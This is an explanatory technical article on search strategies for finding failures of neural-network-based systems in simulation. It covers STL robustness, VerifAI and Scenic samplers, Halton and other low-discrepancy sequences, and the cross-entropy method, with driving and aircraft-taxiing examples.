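# Search strategies for finding failures of learned systems in simulated scenarios

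## What does it mean to falsify a learned system in simulation?

Falsification is the search for a scenario in which a system violates a requirement. Engineers apply it to machines that act in a physical environment over time, such as cars, aircraft and robots. They search in a simulator because staging near-collisions on a real road is dangerous and slow. The system must meet the requirement in every scenario the engineers allow, so a single scenario in which it fails, called a counterexample, proves that the system does not meet the requirement.

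Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Those two tasks require a model of how often each disturbance occurs in reality. Falsification needs no such model and accepts any failure, however unlikely, but it cannot prove that a system has no failures. Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to either find a failure or prove that none exists, but it must cover every possible execution and is often impractical for large systems.

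A learned system has at least one component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and large networks are a standard case. The tester supplies a scenario, runs the simulation and examines the result.

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, is a typical subject of falsification. A neural network estimates the plane's sideways offset from the centerline and its heading error from the image of a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 metres of the centerline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in the flight simulator X-Plane in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of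 a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. For each test, the team set the plane's starting position and orientation, one of six cloud types, the amount of rain and the time of day, and then ran the simulation for 30 seconds. Meaningful quantities like these are called scenario parameters or semantic parameters, and all the allowed combinations of their values make up the parameter space.

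### The loop, step by step

The team ran these tests with VerifAI, an open-source Python toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents the toolkit's first version, and one of its examples covers every step of the loop.

A self-driving car has to get round a broken-down car and some traffic cones that block the road. It stays in its lane until a neural network estimates that the cones are less than 15 metres away, and then it changes lane. The engineer first defines the parameter space. The code in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* lets the cruising speed range from 10 to 20 and the reaction time from 0.7 to 1, and it also varies the cones' positions slightly and the broken-down car's colour.

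The sampler, an algorithm, then chooses the next scenario to simulate by picking a point in the parameter space, which consists of one value per parameter. VerifAI sends this point to the simulator, which sets up the scene, runs it and returns a trajectory, a record over time of positions, speeds and any other quantities the requirement uses. According to VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies*, a run of the cones scene lasts about 16 seconds of simulated time, and may take longer in real time because of rendering and calls to the neural network.

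A monitor then computes the robustness of the trajectory, a number that is positive if the car met the requirement, negative if it violated it, and close to zero if it barely did either. VerifAI records each counterexample in an error table with one column per scenario parameter, and can keep the harmless runs in a second table. The sampler then picks the next point, which may or may not depend on the score, and the loop repeats until it reaches a number of simulations or seconds that the user set in advance. VerifAI continues after the first counterexample because its users want a full table to analyse. Other tools stop at the first one, so the number of simulations needed to find a violation and the number of violations found are different measurements.

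### Why the search runs over parameters and not pixels

In the cones example, the search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the car crashed into the broken-down vehicle. An engineer can act on that finding by adding pictures of cones in front of orange objects to the training data.

Searching over raw images would have been much harder. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and a run contains hundreds of frames. A tester also can't choose those frames freely, since what the camera records in the tenth second depends on how the car steered in the first nine. Errors are hard to define at the image level too. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a traffic cone", so Dreossi and colleagues put the requirement on the behaviour of the whole car and leave the network without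 a specification of its own. Fremont and colleagues add that failures found this way could easily arise in the real world, unlike adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters individual pixels to fool a network.

The search can only find failures that the chosen parameters can express. For example, it can try an orange car only if someone has thought to vary colour. The ranges matter too. If the three colour numbers in VerifAI's sample code stand for red, green and blue, their ranges centre on a brownish orange, so a search with that code starts near the failure. Parameters can also turn out to be useless. The TaxiNet team at first varied a tire mark on the runway but dropped it after experiments showed that it hardly affected the system.

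### From a requirement to a number

Testers usually write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL) or the closely related metric temporal logic (MTL), two formal languages for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest STL statement is an inequality that is true or false at a given moment, such as "speed is at most 120". The operator "always", written G or □, means that a statement is true at every moment of an interval, and "eventually", written F or ◇, means that it is true at some moment of the interval.

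Robustness follows the same construction. For an inequality $h(t) \ge 0$ the robustness at time $t$ is simply $h(t)$, the margin. For the two operators it is

$$\rho(\text{always } \varphi) = \min_{a \le t \le b} \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\text{eventually } \varphi) = \max_{a \le t \le b} \rho(\varphi, t).$$

An "always" requirement takes the lowest value its condition reaches over time, and an "eventually" requirement takes the highest. "Not" flips the sign of a value, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

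Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a case with a simulated vehicle with automatic transmission. Nothing in this vehicle is learned, but the arithmetic would be no different for a neural controller. The requirement, AT1, is that the speed never exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The margin at each moment is $120 - \text{speed}(t)$, so

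$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \bigl(120 - \text{speed}(t)\bigr) = 120 - \max_{0 \le t \le 20} \text{speed}(t).$$

The search varies the throttle and the brake over a 50-second run. Each is a continuous signal that the simulator interpolates from control points, which are values at fixed times. The throttle has seven control points, each between 0 and 100, and the brake has three, each between 0 and 325, so a scenario is a list of ten numbers.

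Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, with no braking, gives a top speed of 119.6 inside the window and a robustness of about +0.4. The vehicle passes 120 shortly after the twentieth second, when the requirement no longer applies. Full throttle at all seven points gives a speed of 120.2 at the twentieth second and a robustness of about −0.2, so this input is a counterexample. The throttle points are 8.3 seconds apart, so the two inputs are identical for the first 16.7 seconds, and the different outcomes result from the last 3.3 seconds of the window.

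A pass/fail verdict would score the first of these runs the same as one in which the vehicle never moved. Their robustness values are +0.4 and +120, and a search can use that difference as guidance.

Operators can also nest. In many TaxiNet tests the plane started up to 8 metres off the centerline, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement: within 10 seconds the plane must come within 1.5 metres of the centerline, and then stay there until the end of the run. That is an "always" inside an "eventually". Writing $e(t)$ for the distance from the centerline,

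$$\rho = \max_{0 \le s \le 10} \; \min_{s \le t \le 30} \bigl(1.5 - e(t)\bigr).$$

The inner minimum never decreases as $s$ moves later, because a later start leaves less time in which the plane can stray. So $s = 10$ is always best, and the score depends only on the worst moment between seconds 10 and 30. A plane that strays at most 2.1 metres in that period scores −0.6.

A requirement on two quantities can combine "and" with "not". For example, Corso and colleagues give the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. The rule's robustness is the minimum over time of the larger of $d_h - 500$ and $d_v - 100$, where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. If the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically, the two terms are −50 and +30, so the margin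 at that moment is +30 and the rule holds.

A monitor can be a line or two of code. For each of the other vehicles, the monitor in VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* takes the smallest distance over the run and subtracts 5, which gives the robustness of "always stay at least 5 metres away". Sign conventions differ between papers, so scores need to be compared with care. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving rule a positive score when the car breaks it. Fremont and colleagues describe the robustness of the strict 1.5-metre requirement as the greatest deviation beyond the limit, where the usual convention puts a minus sign in front.

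### Falsification as minimisation

With a number for every run, the search becomes an optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ stand for a point in the parameter space, $\text{sim}(\theta)$ for the trajectory that the simulator returns, and $\varphi$ for the requirement. The task is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \rho\bigl(\varphi, \text{sim}(\theta)\bigr),$$

and any $\theta$ with a value below zero is a counterexample. The search does not need the true minimum. In the transmission example −0.2 is as good a refutation as −20 would be.

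Minimizing $\rho$ is harder because the system is a black box. The sampler receives only the value of $\rho$ for each $\theta$ it tries, so it has no gradient to follow. The nested minima and maxima also put kinks in the function, since a small change in $\theta$ can shift the worst moment of a run from one event to another. Falsification tools therefore rely on methods that need only the values of $\rho$, and these methods search poorly where robustness is a poor guide to failure.

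### Passive and active samplers

Unlike a passive sampler, an active sampler uses the results of earlier simulations, so it cannot run without a monitor. For a passive sampler, the monitor is optional and only provides the results reported in the tables.

VerifAI offers six samplers, though no single list has all of them. Dreossi and colleagues named five in 2019. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added a sixth, based on multi-armed bandits. This sampler has its own documentation page but is missing from the main list in VerifAI's *Search Techniques*.

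| Sampler | How it chooses the next scenario | Dreossi and colleagues | Documentation of VerifAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | draws from a fixed distribution | passive | passive |
| Halton | follows a fixed sequence of evenly spread points | passive | passive |
| Simulated annealing | steps from the current scenario to another, then keeps or drops the step according to its score | passive | active |
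| Cross-entropy | shifts probability towards values that produced low scores | active | active |
| Bayesian optimization | fits a surrogate, a cheap model that predicts scores, and uses it to pick a promising point | active | active |
| Multi-armed bandit | weighs ranges that yielded counterexamples against ranges it has seldom tried | not yet in the toolkit | active |

The two sources disagree about whether simulated annealing is a passive sampler. Dreossi and colleagues say it is, in the same sentence that defines passive samplers as those that use no feedback from the simulation. But simulated annealing needs that feedback, because it decides whether to move by comparing the score of a new scenario with the score of the current one. Without scores it would be a random walk, so the documentation is right not to class it as passive under that definition.

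### How a Scenic program hands over control

Many VerifAI users describe their scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. A fixed distribution suits passive sampling but not active sampling, which changes how it chooses tests as results come in. Fremont and colleagues solved this problem with external parameters, values that a Scenic program lets an outside sampler choose.

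To let VerifAI choose a value in a program, a user replaces `Range(5, 15)` with `VerifaiRange(5, 15)`. VerifAI uses the Halton sampler by default, and one more line of code switches to another sampler. The rest of the program stays random as before, so a tester can draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution while Bayesian optimization sets the distance between them.

Chang and colleagues give a program of this mixed kind for a four-way intersection. The outside sampler controls four numbers: the target speed of the car under test, its braking force, the distance at which it brakes, and the speed of the other car. Scenic picks the intersection and lane at random. The same four numbers can therefore get different scores at different intersections. An active sampler receives the score but not the intersection, so it can't distinguish this variation from noise.

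Scenic programs also contain constraints, such as that one car must be visible from another. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, the outside sampler supplies its values first, Scenic draws everything else, and then Scenic checks the constraints. If the scene breaks one, Scenic rejects it and requests new values from the outside sampler. VerifAI's own sampler for Scenic programs allows 2,000 such attempts by default.

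A rejected scene never reaches the simulator, so it has no robustness value, but an active sampler needs a score before it makes its next choice. Scenic's source code substitutes 1 by default. The developers chose a positive number so that the cross-entropy sampler would leave its distribution unchanged, and a comment in the code tells users of other active samplers to set a suitable value by hand. Bayesian optimization, for example, would treat the 1 as a measurement. If ordinary scenes score around 20, as they might when robustness is a clearance in metres, the rejected region of the parameter space would look like the most promising place to search, whereas if they score around 0.1, it would look like the safest.

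### What a simulation costs

Choosing the next scenario carefully is worthwhile because simulations are slow. Viswanadha and colleagues, who used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic rendering, identify the simulator as the bottleneck of the loop, at a minute or more per scenario in some cases. Simulation was still slow five years later, despite faster hardware. In November 2026, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) reported tens of seconds to several minutes per scenario in CARLA and BeamNG.tech, another detailed driving simulator. Simpler simulators, which skip the camera images and detailed physics, were only 1.8 to 4 times faster in its tests and sometimes gave a different verdict on the same scenario.

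Every search has a budget, which is a maximum number of simulations or amount of time. Sorokin and colleagues allowed between 2.5 and 6 hours per search. At one minute per run, a three-hour search allows only 180 simulations. Simulators that need less computation allow more runs. The TaxiNet team simulated over 4,000 random runs of 30 seconds each, or about 33 hours of simulated taxiing.

Researchers usually compare samplers by sample efficiency, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues define as the number of candidate inputs a method generates and simulates before it finds a counterexample. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition among verification and falsification tools, reports the same count. The count excludes the sampler's own computing time, which is reasonable when each simulation takes a minute but less so when it takes a fraction of a second.

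Most samplers make random choices, so one successful search is weak evidence that a sampler works well. Researchers therefore repeat the search and report both the number of simulations a successful search takes and the falsification rate, which is the share of repeats that find a counterexample within the budget. Either number can mislead without the other. With a budget of 200 simulations, for example, a sampler might succeed in only one search out of ten but take just 30 simulations when it does. A user who restarts it until it succeeds will run nine failed searches on average, for a total of about 1,830 simulations per counterexample. A sampler that always succeeds after 120 simulations needs far fewer, even though its successful searches take longer.

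## How far does sampling without feedback get?

Uniform random sampling, the simplest passive sampler, draws each scenario independently and gives every point of the parameter space the same chance. Its success depends on the size of the violating region, the part of the parameter space that consists of counterexamples. Let $p$ be the probability that one draw lands there. A draw misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

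$$P(\text{at least one counterexample in } n \text{ simulations}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The expected number of simulations up to and including the first counterexample is $1/p$.

| $p$ | Expected wait | Chance within 10 | Chance within 100 | Chance within 1,000 | Simulations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 99.997% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 299 |
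| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |

The expected number of simulations needed to find a failure, $1/p$, is too few to rely on. When failures are rare, about 37% of searches find nothing in that many simulations, and a 95% chance of success takes three times as many. For $p = 0.001$, those 3,000 simulations take about 50 hours at one minute per run.

The number of parameters affects the wait only through $p$. Adding ten parameters that have no effect on the outcome leaves both $p$ and the wait unchanged. But if a failure requires each of ten parameters to lie in one particular half of its range, then $p = 1/2^{10}$, or about 0.001.

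Uniform sampling has no settings to tune, and it can use as many machines as the tester has, because no draw depends on an earlier result. An active sampler is therefore worth using only if it needs clearly fewer than $1/p$ simulations. It can need more than that if misleading scores lead it into a safe region. Where failures are common, there is little to gain. In one of VerifAI's examples, Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, varying the cart's starting position and rotation and the pole's mass and length. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. The caption calls these samples random, though the text describes them as guided by a reward function. If they were random, uniform sampling would find a failure after about 26 runs on average, and even a perfect sampler would save only 25 runs.

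### The Halton sequence

Independent draws clump in some places and leave holes in others. A quasi-random sequence avoids this by following a fixed rule that keeps putting new points into the gaps between old ones. In one dimension the rule goes back to Johannes van der Corput, who published it in 1935. Faure, Kritzer and Pillichshammer (2015), in *From van der Corput to modern constructions of sequences*, describe it as a reflection of digits: write the number $n$ in some base $b$, reverse the digits and put them behind the point. In symbols,

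$$n = a_0 + a_1 b + a_2 b^2 + \dots \quad\longrightarrow\quad \phi_b(n) = \frac{a_0}{b} + \frac{a_1}{b^2} + \frac{a_2}{b^3} + \dots$$

The Halton sequence, from 1960, extends this to several parameters by giving each its own prime base, 2 for the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. In base 3, for example, 5 is written as 12. Reversing the digits and putting them after the point gives 0.21, which is $2/3 + 1/9 = 7/9$.

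A scenario from Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, can serve as an illustration. A pedestrian steps onto the road at a speed between 2 and 10 metres per second when the car is between 30 and 60 metres away. Stretching the Halton points to fit those ranges gives these first five tests:

| $n$ | In base 2 | First coordinate | In base 3 | Second coordinate | Walking speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
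|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 3/4 | 10 | 1/9 | 8 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 1/8 | 11 | 4/9 | 3 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 101 | 5/8 | 12 | 7/9 | 7 | 53.3 |

The sixth point is (3/8, 2/9). If we divide the speed range into halves and the distance range into thirds, each of the six resulting cells contains exactly one of the first six tests. The same is true of any six consecutive points. The remainder when $n$ is divided by 2 determines which half point $n$ falls in, and the remainder when $n$ is divided by 3 determines which third. Because 2 and 3 have no common factor, six consecutive values of $n$ give all six combinations of remainders. Similarly, if we divide the speed range into $2^a$ equal parts and the distance range into $3^b$, any $2^a \cdot 3^b$ consecutive points place exactly one test in each cell.

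A tester can stop the sequence at any point and still have a fairly even set of scenarios. But the plain sequence is deterministic, so repeating a search repeats the same scenarios. If the simulator is deterministic too, the search's falsification rate for a given system and budget is either 0 or 1.

### Discrepancy and what it guarantees

Rescaling every numerical parameter to run from 0 to 1 turns the parameter space into a unit cube $[0,1]^d$. Star discrepancy, the usual measure of evenness, compares the share of points in a box with the box's volume and takes the worst case over all boxes $[0,t)$ that have one corner at the origin:

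$$D_n^* = \sup_{t \in [0,1]^d} \left| \frac{\#\{i : x_i \in [0,t)\}}{n} - \text{vol}\bigl([0,t)\bigr) \right|.$$

The first coordinates of the five points above are all at most 3/4. An interval from 0 to just past 3/4 therefore contains 100% of the points in about 75% of the length. The difference, 0.25, is the star discrepancy of these coordinates.

The star discrepancy of $n$ Halton points is at most $C_d (\log n)^d / n$, where the constant $C_d$ depends on the number of parameters, $d$. The order of this bound can't be improved, because Levin proved a lower bound of the same order for Halton sequences and their generalizations. *A lower bound on the star discrepancy of generalized Halton sequences* (2018) extends Levin's result to rational bases.

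The bound matters because of the Koksma–Hlawka inequality, which limits the error when an average over sampled points stands in for an integral:

$$\left| \int_{[0,1]^d} f(x)\,dx - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) \right| \le V(f)\, D_n^*.$$

Here $V(f)$ is the variation of $f$, roughly how much it rises and falls in total. With random points the typical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so Halton points give far more accurate averages when there are few parameters and $f$ is well-behaved.

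Falsification requires at least one failing simulation, and an accurate average doesn't guarantee one. Let $f$ be 1 in the violating region and 0 elsewhere, so that the integral is $p$ and the average is the share of simulations that fail. If $p$ is smaller than $V(f) D_n^*$, the inequality holds even if no simulation fails. In two or more dimensions, $V(f)$ is generally infinite when the region has a slanted or curved edge, and the inequality then places no limit on the error.

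Even where discrepancy guarantees a hit, it overstates how large the target must be. A formula that Faure and colleagues attribute to Béjian and Faure gives a discrepancy of 0.023 for the first 100 points of the base-2 sequence, counting from zero. The value is the same for intervals that start anywhere, so every interval longer than 2.3% of the range must contain a point. The longest gap is only 1/64 of the range, or 1.6%.

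### Dispersion and coverage

Dispersion measures the holes directly. It is the volume of the largest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains no point:

$$\text{disp}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sup\{\text{vol}(B) : B \text{ contains none of } x_1,\dots,x_n\}.$$

Some definitions use balls instead of boxes. A violating region that contains a box larger than the dispersion cannot escape the search.

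No arrangement of $n$ points gets the dispersion below $1/(n+1)$. Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009), in *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points*, derive this by cutting the cube once through each point, which leaves $n+1$ empty slabs, at least one of them that large. They also prove an upper bound for the Halton–Hammersley set, which uses $k/n$ as one coordinate of point $k$ and Halton coordinates for the rest, so the tester has to fix $n$ in advance. Its dispersion is less than

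$$\frac{2^{d-1}\, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_{d-1}}{n},$$

where $q_i$ is the $i$-th prime. With two parameters this is $4/n$, so 400 such points hit every rectangle that covers at least 1% of the parameter space. Uniform sampling hits a given one with probability 98.2% in 400 draws.

Uniformly random points leave larger holes. For a fixed number of parameters, their expected dispersion shrinks like $(\log n)/n$ (Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues, 2019, *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*). The two methods therefore differ by a factor of $\log n$, which grows slowly.

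Majumdar and colleagues use dispersion to measure how well a set of tests covers the possible scenarios. They call a set of tests $(k, \varepsilon)$-covering if the continuous parameters have dispersion at most $\varepsilon$ and every combination of values of any $k$ discrete parameters occurs in some test. They measure coverage over the scenario parameters rather than inside the neural network because nobody yet understood well which internal properties of a network a test set should cover. The measure doesn't take behaviour into account, so a set of tests can cover the parameter space evenly while the car does the same thing in nearly all of them.

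A violating region is also unlikely to be a box. Suppose two cars collide when they reach a junction at nearly the same time, so that the counterexamples form a diagonal strip $|x-y| < 0.05$ in the unit square. The strip covers 9.75% of the square, and uniform sampling hits it after about 10 draws on average, since its chance of a hit depends only on the region's volume. But the largest upright box that fits inside the strip has an area of only 0.0025, so the $4/n$ bound guarantees a hit only after 1,600 points, although the Halton sequence reaches the strip at its twelfth point.

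### Where many parameters defeat Halton

The guarantees weaken quickly as parameters are added to a scenario. The expression $(\log n)^d/n$ rises with $n$ until $n = e^d$. For ten parameters, this peak is at about 22,000 samples, where the expression is about 450,000 even before it is multiplied by the constant, yet the quantity it bounds can never exceed 1. *Star Discrepancy Bounds of Double Infinite Matrices induced by Lacunary Systems* (2014) describes such a bound as impractical for high-dimensional integration, although a modified Halton sequence by Atanassov has a constant that shrinks exponentially with $d$.

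The dispersion bounds can be compared directly. For 1,000 simulations, the formulas of Dumitrescu and Jiang and of Hinrichs and colleagues give:

| Parameters | Halton–Hammersley: largest empty box is below | Uniform: expected largest empty box is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 5 | no guarantee | 0.28 |
| 10 | no guarantee | 0.50 |

Both columns give proven bounds, and real points may do much better. Still, Halton points lose their proven advantage by four parameters. The number of uniform points needed for a given expected dispersion grows only linearly with $d$. Some growth is unavoidable for any method. According to *On the size of the largest empty box amidst a point set* (2015), every set of $n$ points leaves an empty box of volume at least $c_d/n$, where $c_d$ grows at least roughly as fast as $\log d$.

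Halton points also cover some pairs of parameters poorly in high dimensions. The seventh and eighth parameters use bases 17 and 19. The numbers 1 to 16 have a single digit in both bases, so the first 16 points have coordinates $(n/17, n/19)$ in these two dimensions and lie on a straight line. If those parameters were the density of the fog and the speed of another car, the first 16 simulations would never combine thick fog with a slow car. Later points fall on parallel lines. With a budget of 180 runs, this can waste much of the search.

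*Gain coefficients for scrambled Halton points* (2023) recommends giving smaller bases to the most important variables, since smaller bases tend to spread points better. This helps if the tester knows which variables those are. Another common remedy is to skip the first 20 or so points. Scrambling is more thorough. It shuffles the digits before they are placed after the radix point. The algorithm in *A randomized Halton algorithm in R* (2017) draws a random permutation of the digits $0, \dots, b-1$ for each digit position. In base 17, it might turn every leading 1 into a 9 and every leading 2 into a 4. This breaks up the line, while each seventeenth of the range still gets about the same number of points.

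Scrambling also restores randomness, so a tester can repeat a search with different points and estimate a falsification rate. The Python package described in *QMCPy* (2025) generates several independent randomizations at once. Its sample code produces 16 randomized versions of a set of 1,024 points in 52 dimensions.

### Grids, Latin hypercubes, Sobol points and lattices

A grid with ten values per parameter needs 100 simulations for two parameters and 100,000 for five. If only one of two parameters affects the outcome, the 100 runs amount to ten different tests, each run ten times. A grid also leaves large empty strips between its columns of points. In a ten-by-ten grid with a point at the centre of each cell, each strip covers a tenth of the parameter space.

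Latin hypercube sampling avoids the repetition. It divides each parameter's range into $n$ equal slices and places $n$ points so that each slice contains exactly one, pairing slices at random across parameters. This covers each parameter evenly but leaves combinations to chance, and the tester must choose $n$ beforehand.

Sobol points (1967) use base 2 for every parameter and reorder the coordinates differently for each one. This avoids large primes, but Sobol points work best when the number of points is a power of two. Halton points are less sensitive to the sample size. A lattice steps through the cube by fixed irrational amounts: point $i$ of $m$ is $(i/m, \{i\alpha_1\}, \{i\alpha_2\}, \dots)$, where the braces denote the fractional part.

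Points can also be chosen specifically to keep the holes small. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) constructs a set of 32 points in the square whose largest empty box has an area of 1/16. Removing any one point leaves an empty box of area 1/8.

### What evenly spread tests have found

Early work on learned systems used these methods mainly to map the mistakes of image classifiers. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3 on 1,000 lattice samples. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the lanes. Inception-v3 did better overall but had an isolated failure among correct answers.

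The team then asked which mistakes would cause a crash in a simulated automatic braking system. They ran the braking model once with a perfect classifier and once with one that is always wrong, and focused on the starting speeds and distances where the two runs ended differently. At 25 miles per hour and 40 metres, with the car in AlexNet's blind spot, the robustness was −24.60, which means a collision. The isolated failure of Inception-v3 was harmless because it occurred at 4.88 metres, and the system uses the classifier only beyond 30 metres, where its radar no longer reaches.

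In a second braking system, a network had to recognise cows on the road. Halton and grid sampling found the same cluster of errors, and most of the misclassified images led to a collision in simulation.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road, chosen by Halton sampling. SqueezeDet, a detector built for driving, had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road towards the right, and the general-purpose detector Yolo had one on the far left. The paper argues that uniform sampling would have difficulty finding isolated failures of this kind, but neither 2017 study reports a uniform baseline. Halton sampling was probably unnecessary for finding the clusters, at least, because about 20 of 1,000 uniform samples would fall in a blind spot that covers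 2% of the space.

Majumdar and colleagues did make the comparison, in the pedestrian scenario. The car's controller was a neural network trained on 403 samples in which pedestrians always walked at 1 metre per second. In 100 runs each, uniform sampling produced 7 collisions and Halton sampling 10. That difference is about the size of ordinary chance variation in a single set of 100 random runs, and they report no repeats. A second experiment used wider ranges and several budgets:

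| Simulations | Failed runs, uniform | Failed runs, Halton | Dispersion, uniform | Dispersion, Halton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 14 | 16 | 0.051 | 0.029 |
| 400 | 35 | 33 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

Halton sampling needed roughly half as many simulations as uniform sampling to reach a given dispersion. It did not keep producing more failures, and by 400 runs it had found two fewer than uniform sampling. Its estimate of the failure share was already 8% after 50 runs and barely changed after that, which is the kind of accuracy that low discrepancy helps with. In the long run, a share $p$ of each sampler's simulations fail, because neither sampler concentrates its runs where failures are frequent.

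Covering the parameter space evenly also makes each parameter's influence easy to see. In another test, the same kind of network drove a car behind another car, and Halton points set the starting gap, the lead car's speed and the fog density. The network's car moved less than 5 metres in 16 of 100 runs, and 15 of those 16 had a fog density in the upper half of the range.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried adding feedback to the pedestrian search. They ran 85 Halton points, took the five with the highest collision speeds and made three steps of simulated annealing from each. This search found 20 collisions in 100 runs, up from 10 without feedback, partly because the extra steps started from scenarios that already failed. For retraining a network on its failures, Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers when the tester wants varied examples and active samplers when similar counterexamples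 will do.

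## How do cross-entropy and simulated annealing use feedback?

The cross-entropy method maintains a probability distribution over the parameter space and shifts it towards scenarios with low robustness. Simulated annealing maintains a single scenario and repeatedly tries changes to it. Neither method models how robustness depends on the parameters.

### Cross-entropy and rare events

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate very small probabilities. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a network with five edges of random length, where the shortest path through the network has a length of at least 2 about 1.3 times in 100,000. Plain random sampling needed 100 million draws to estimate this probability with a relative error of 3%. The cross-entropy method needed 105,000, and it used the first 5,000 to determine which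 edges to lengthen and by how much.

In falsification, the rare event is a violation. Let $f(\theta; u)$ be the distribution from which the search starts, such as the uniform one, and let $p$ again be the probability that one draw from it is a counterexample. The ideal distribution would be the starting distribution restricted to the violating region:

$$g^*(\theta) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[\rho(\theta) < 0]\; f(\theta; u)}{p}.$$

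Every draw from $g^*$ would be a counterexample, but nobody can sample from it without already knowing the violating region. The method therefore picks a manageable family of distributions $f(\theta; v)$, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to $g^*$. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(g^*, f_v) = \mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln g^*(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{g^*}[\ln f(\theta; v)].$$

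The first term doesn't depend on $v$. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy, so the method minimises a mismatch between two distributions and not robustness itself. If we replace the expectation with a sum over simulated scenarios, the task becomes

$$\max_v \sum_{i:\, \rho(\theta_i) < 0} \ln f(\theta_i; v),$$

which is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to the counterexamples.

When violations are rare, a batch of simulations contains none, and there is nothing to fit. The method solves this problem by relaxing the threshold. It fits the distribution to the best scenarios in the batch, even if all of them are safe, and draws the next batch from the result. One round has four steps:

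1. Draw $N$ scenarios from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Keep a fixed fraction with the lowest robustness, often between 1% and 10%. These are the elites.
3. Fit a new distribution to the elites by maximum likelihood, and call its parameters $w_t$.
4. Move part of the way towards it: $v_t = \alpha w_t + (1-\alpha) v_{t-1}$.

Estimating a probability also requires weighting each elite sample to correct for the changed distribution, but a search for failures can leave the weights out.

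In another example from the tutorial, De Boer and colleagues searched for a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. Uniform sampling takes 1,024 attempts on average to find it, the same as for a failure that needs ten parameters in the correct half of their ranges. Their score counted the places where a guess matched the string. They used batches of 50 and kept the top tenth, and by the third batch, after 150 evaluations, at least a tenth of the guesses were completely correct. The search was this fast because the score rewarded each correct place separately. With a score that showed only whether the whole string was right, most batches would have given no guidance.

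The same example shows why step 4 moves the probabilities only part of the way toward the fitted values. The first fit set four of the ten probabilities to 0 or 1. All four happened to be right, but a wrong one would have excluded the correct string from every later batch. De Boer and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.9.

Batches are slow to run when each simulation takes a minute. For problems of this kind, the tutorial suggests drawing five to ten times as many samples per batch as there are quantities to estimate. Ten quantities would require 50 to 100 simulations per batch, so a budget of 180 simulations allows only two or three rounds.

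*Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* (Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos, 2012) applied the method to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as gear changes. It presented several families of input distributions, and the choice of family determines what a search can learn. If each of ten parameters is divided into five intervals, a table with a probability for every combination could represent any interaction between the parameters, but it would have almost 9.8 million entries. Using a separate table for each parameter reduces the total to 50 entries but leaves out the interactions. Cross-entropy remains a common baseline for newer methods, for example in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026).

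### VerifAI's buckets

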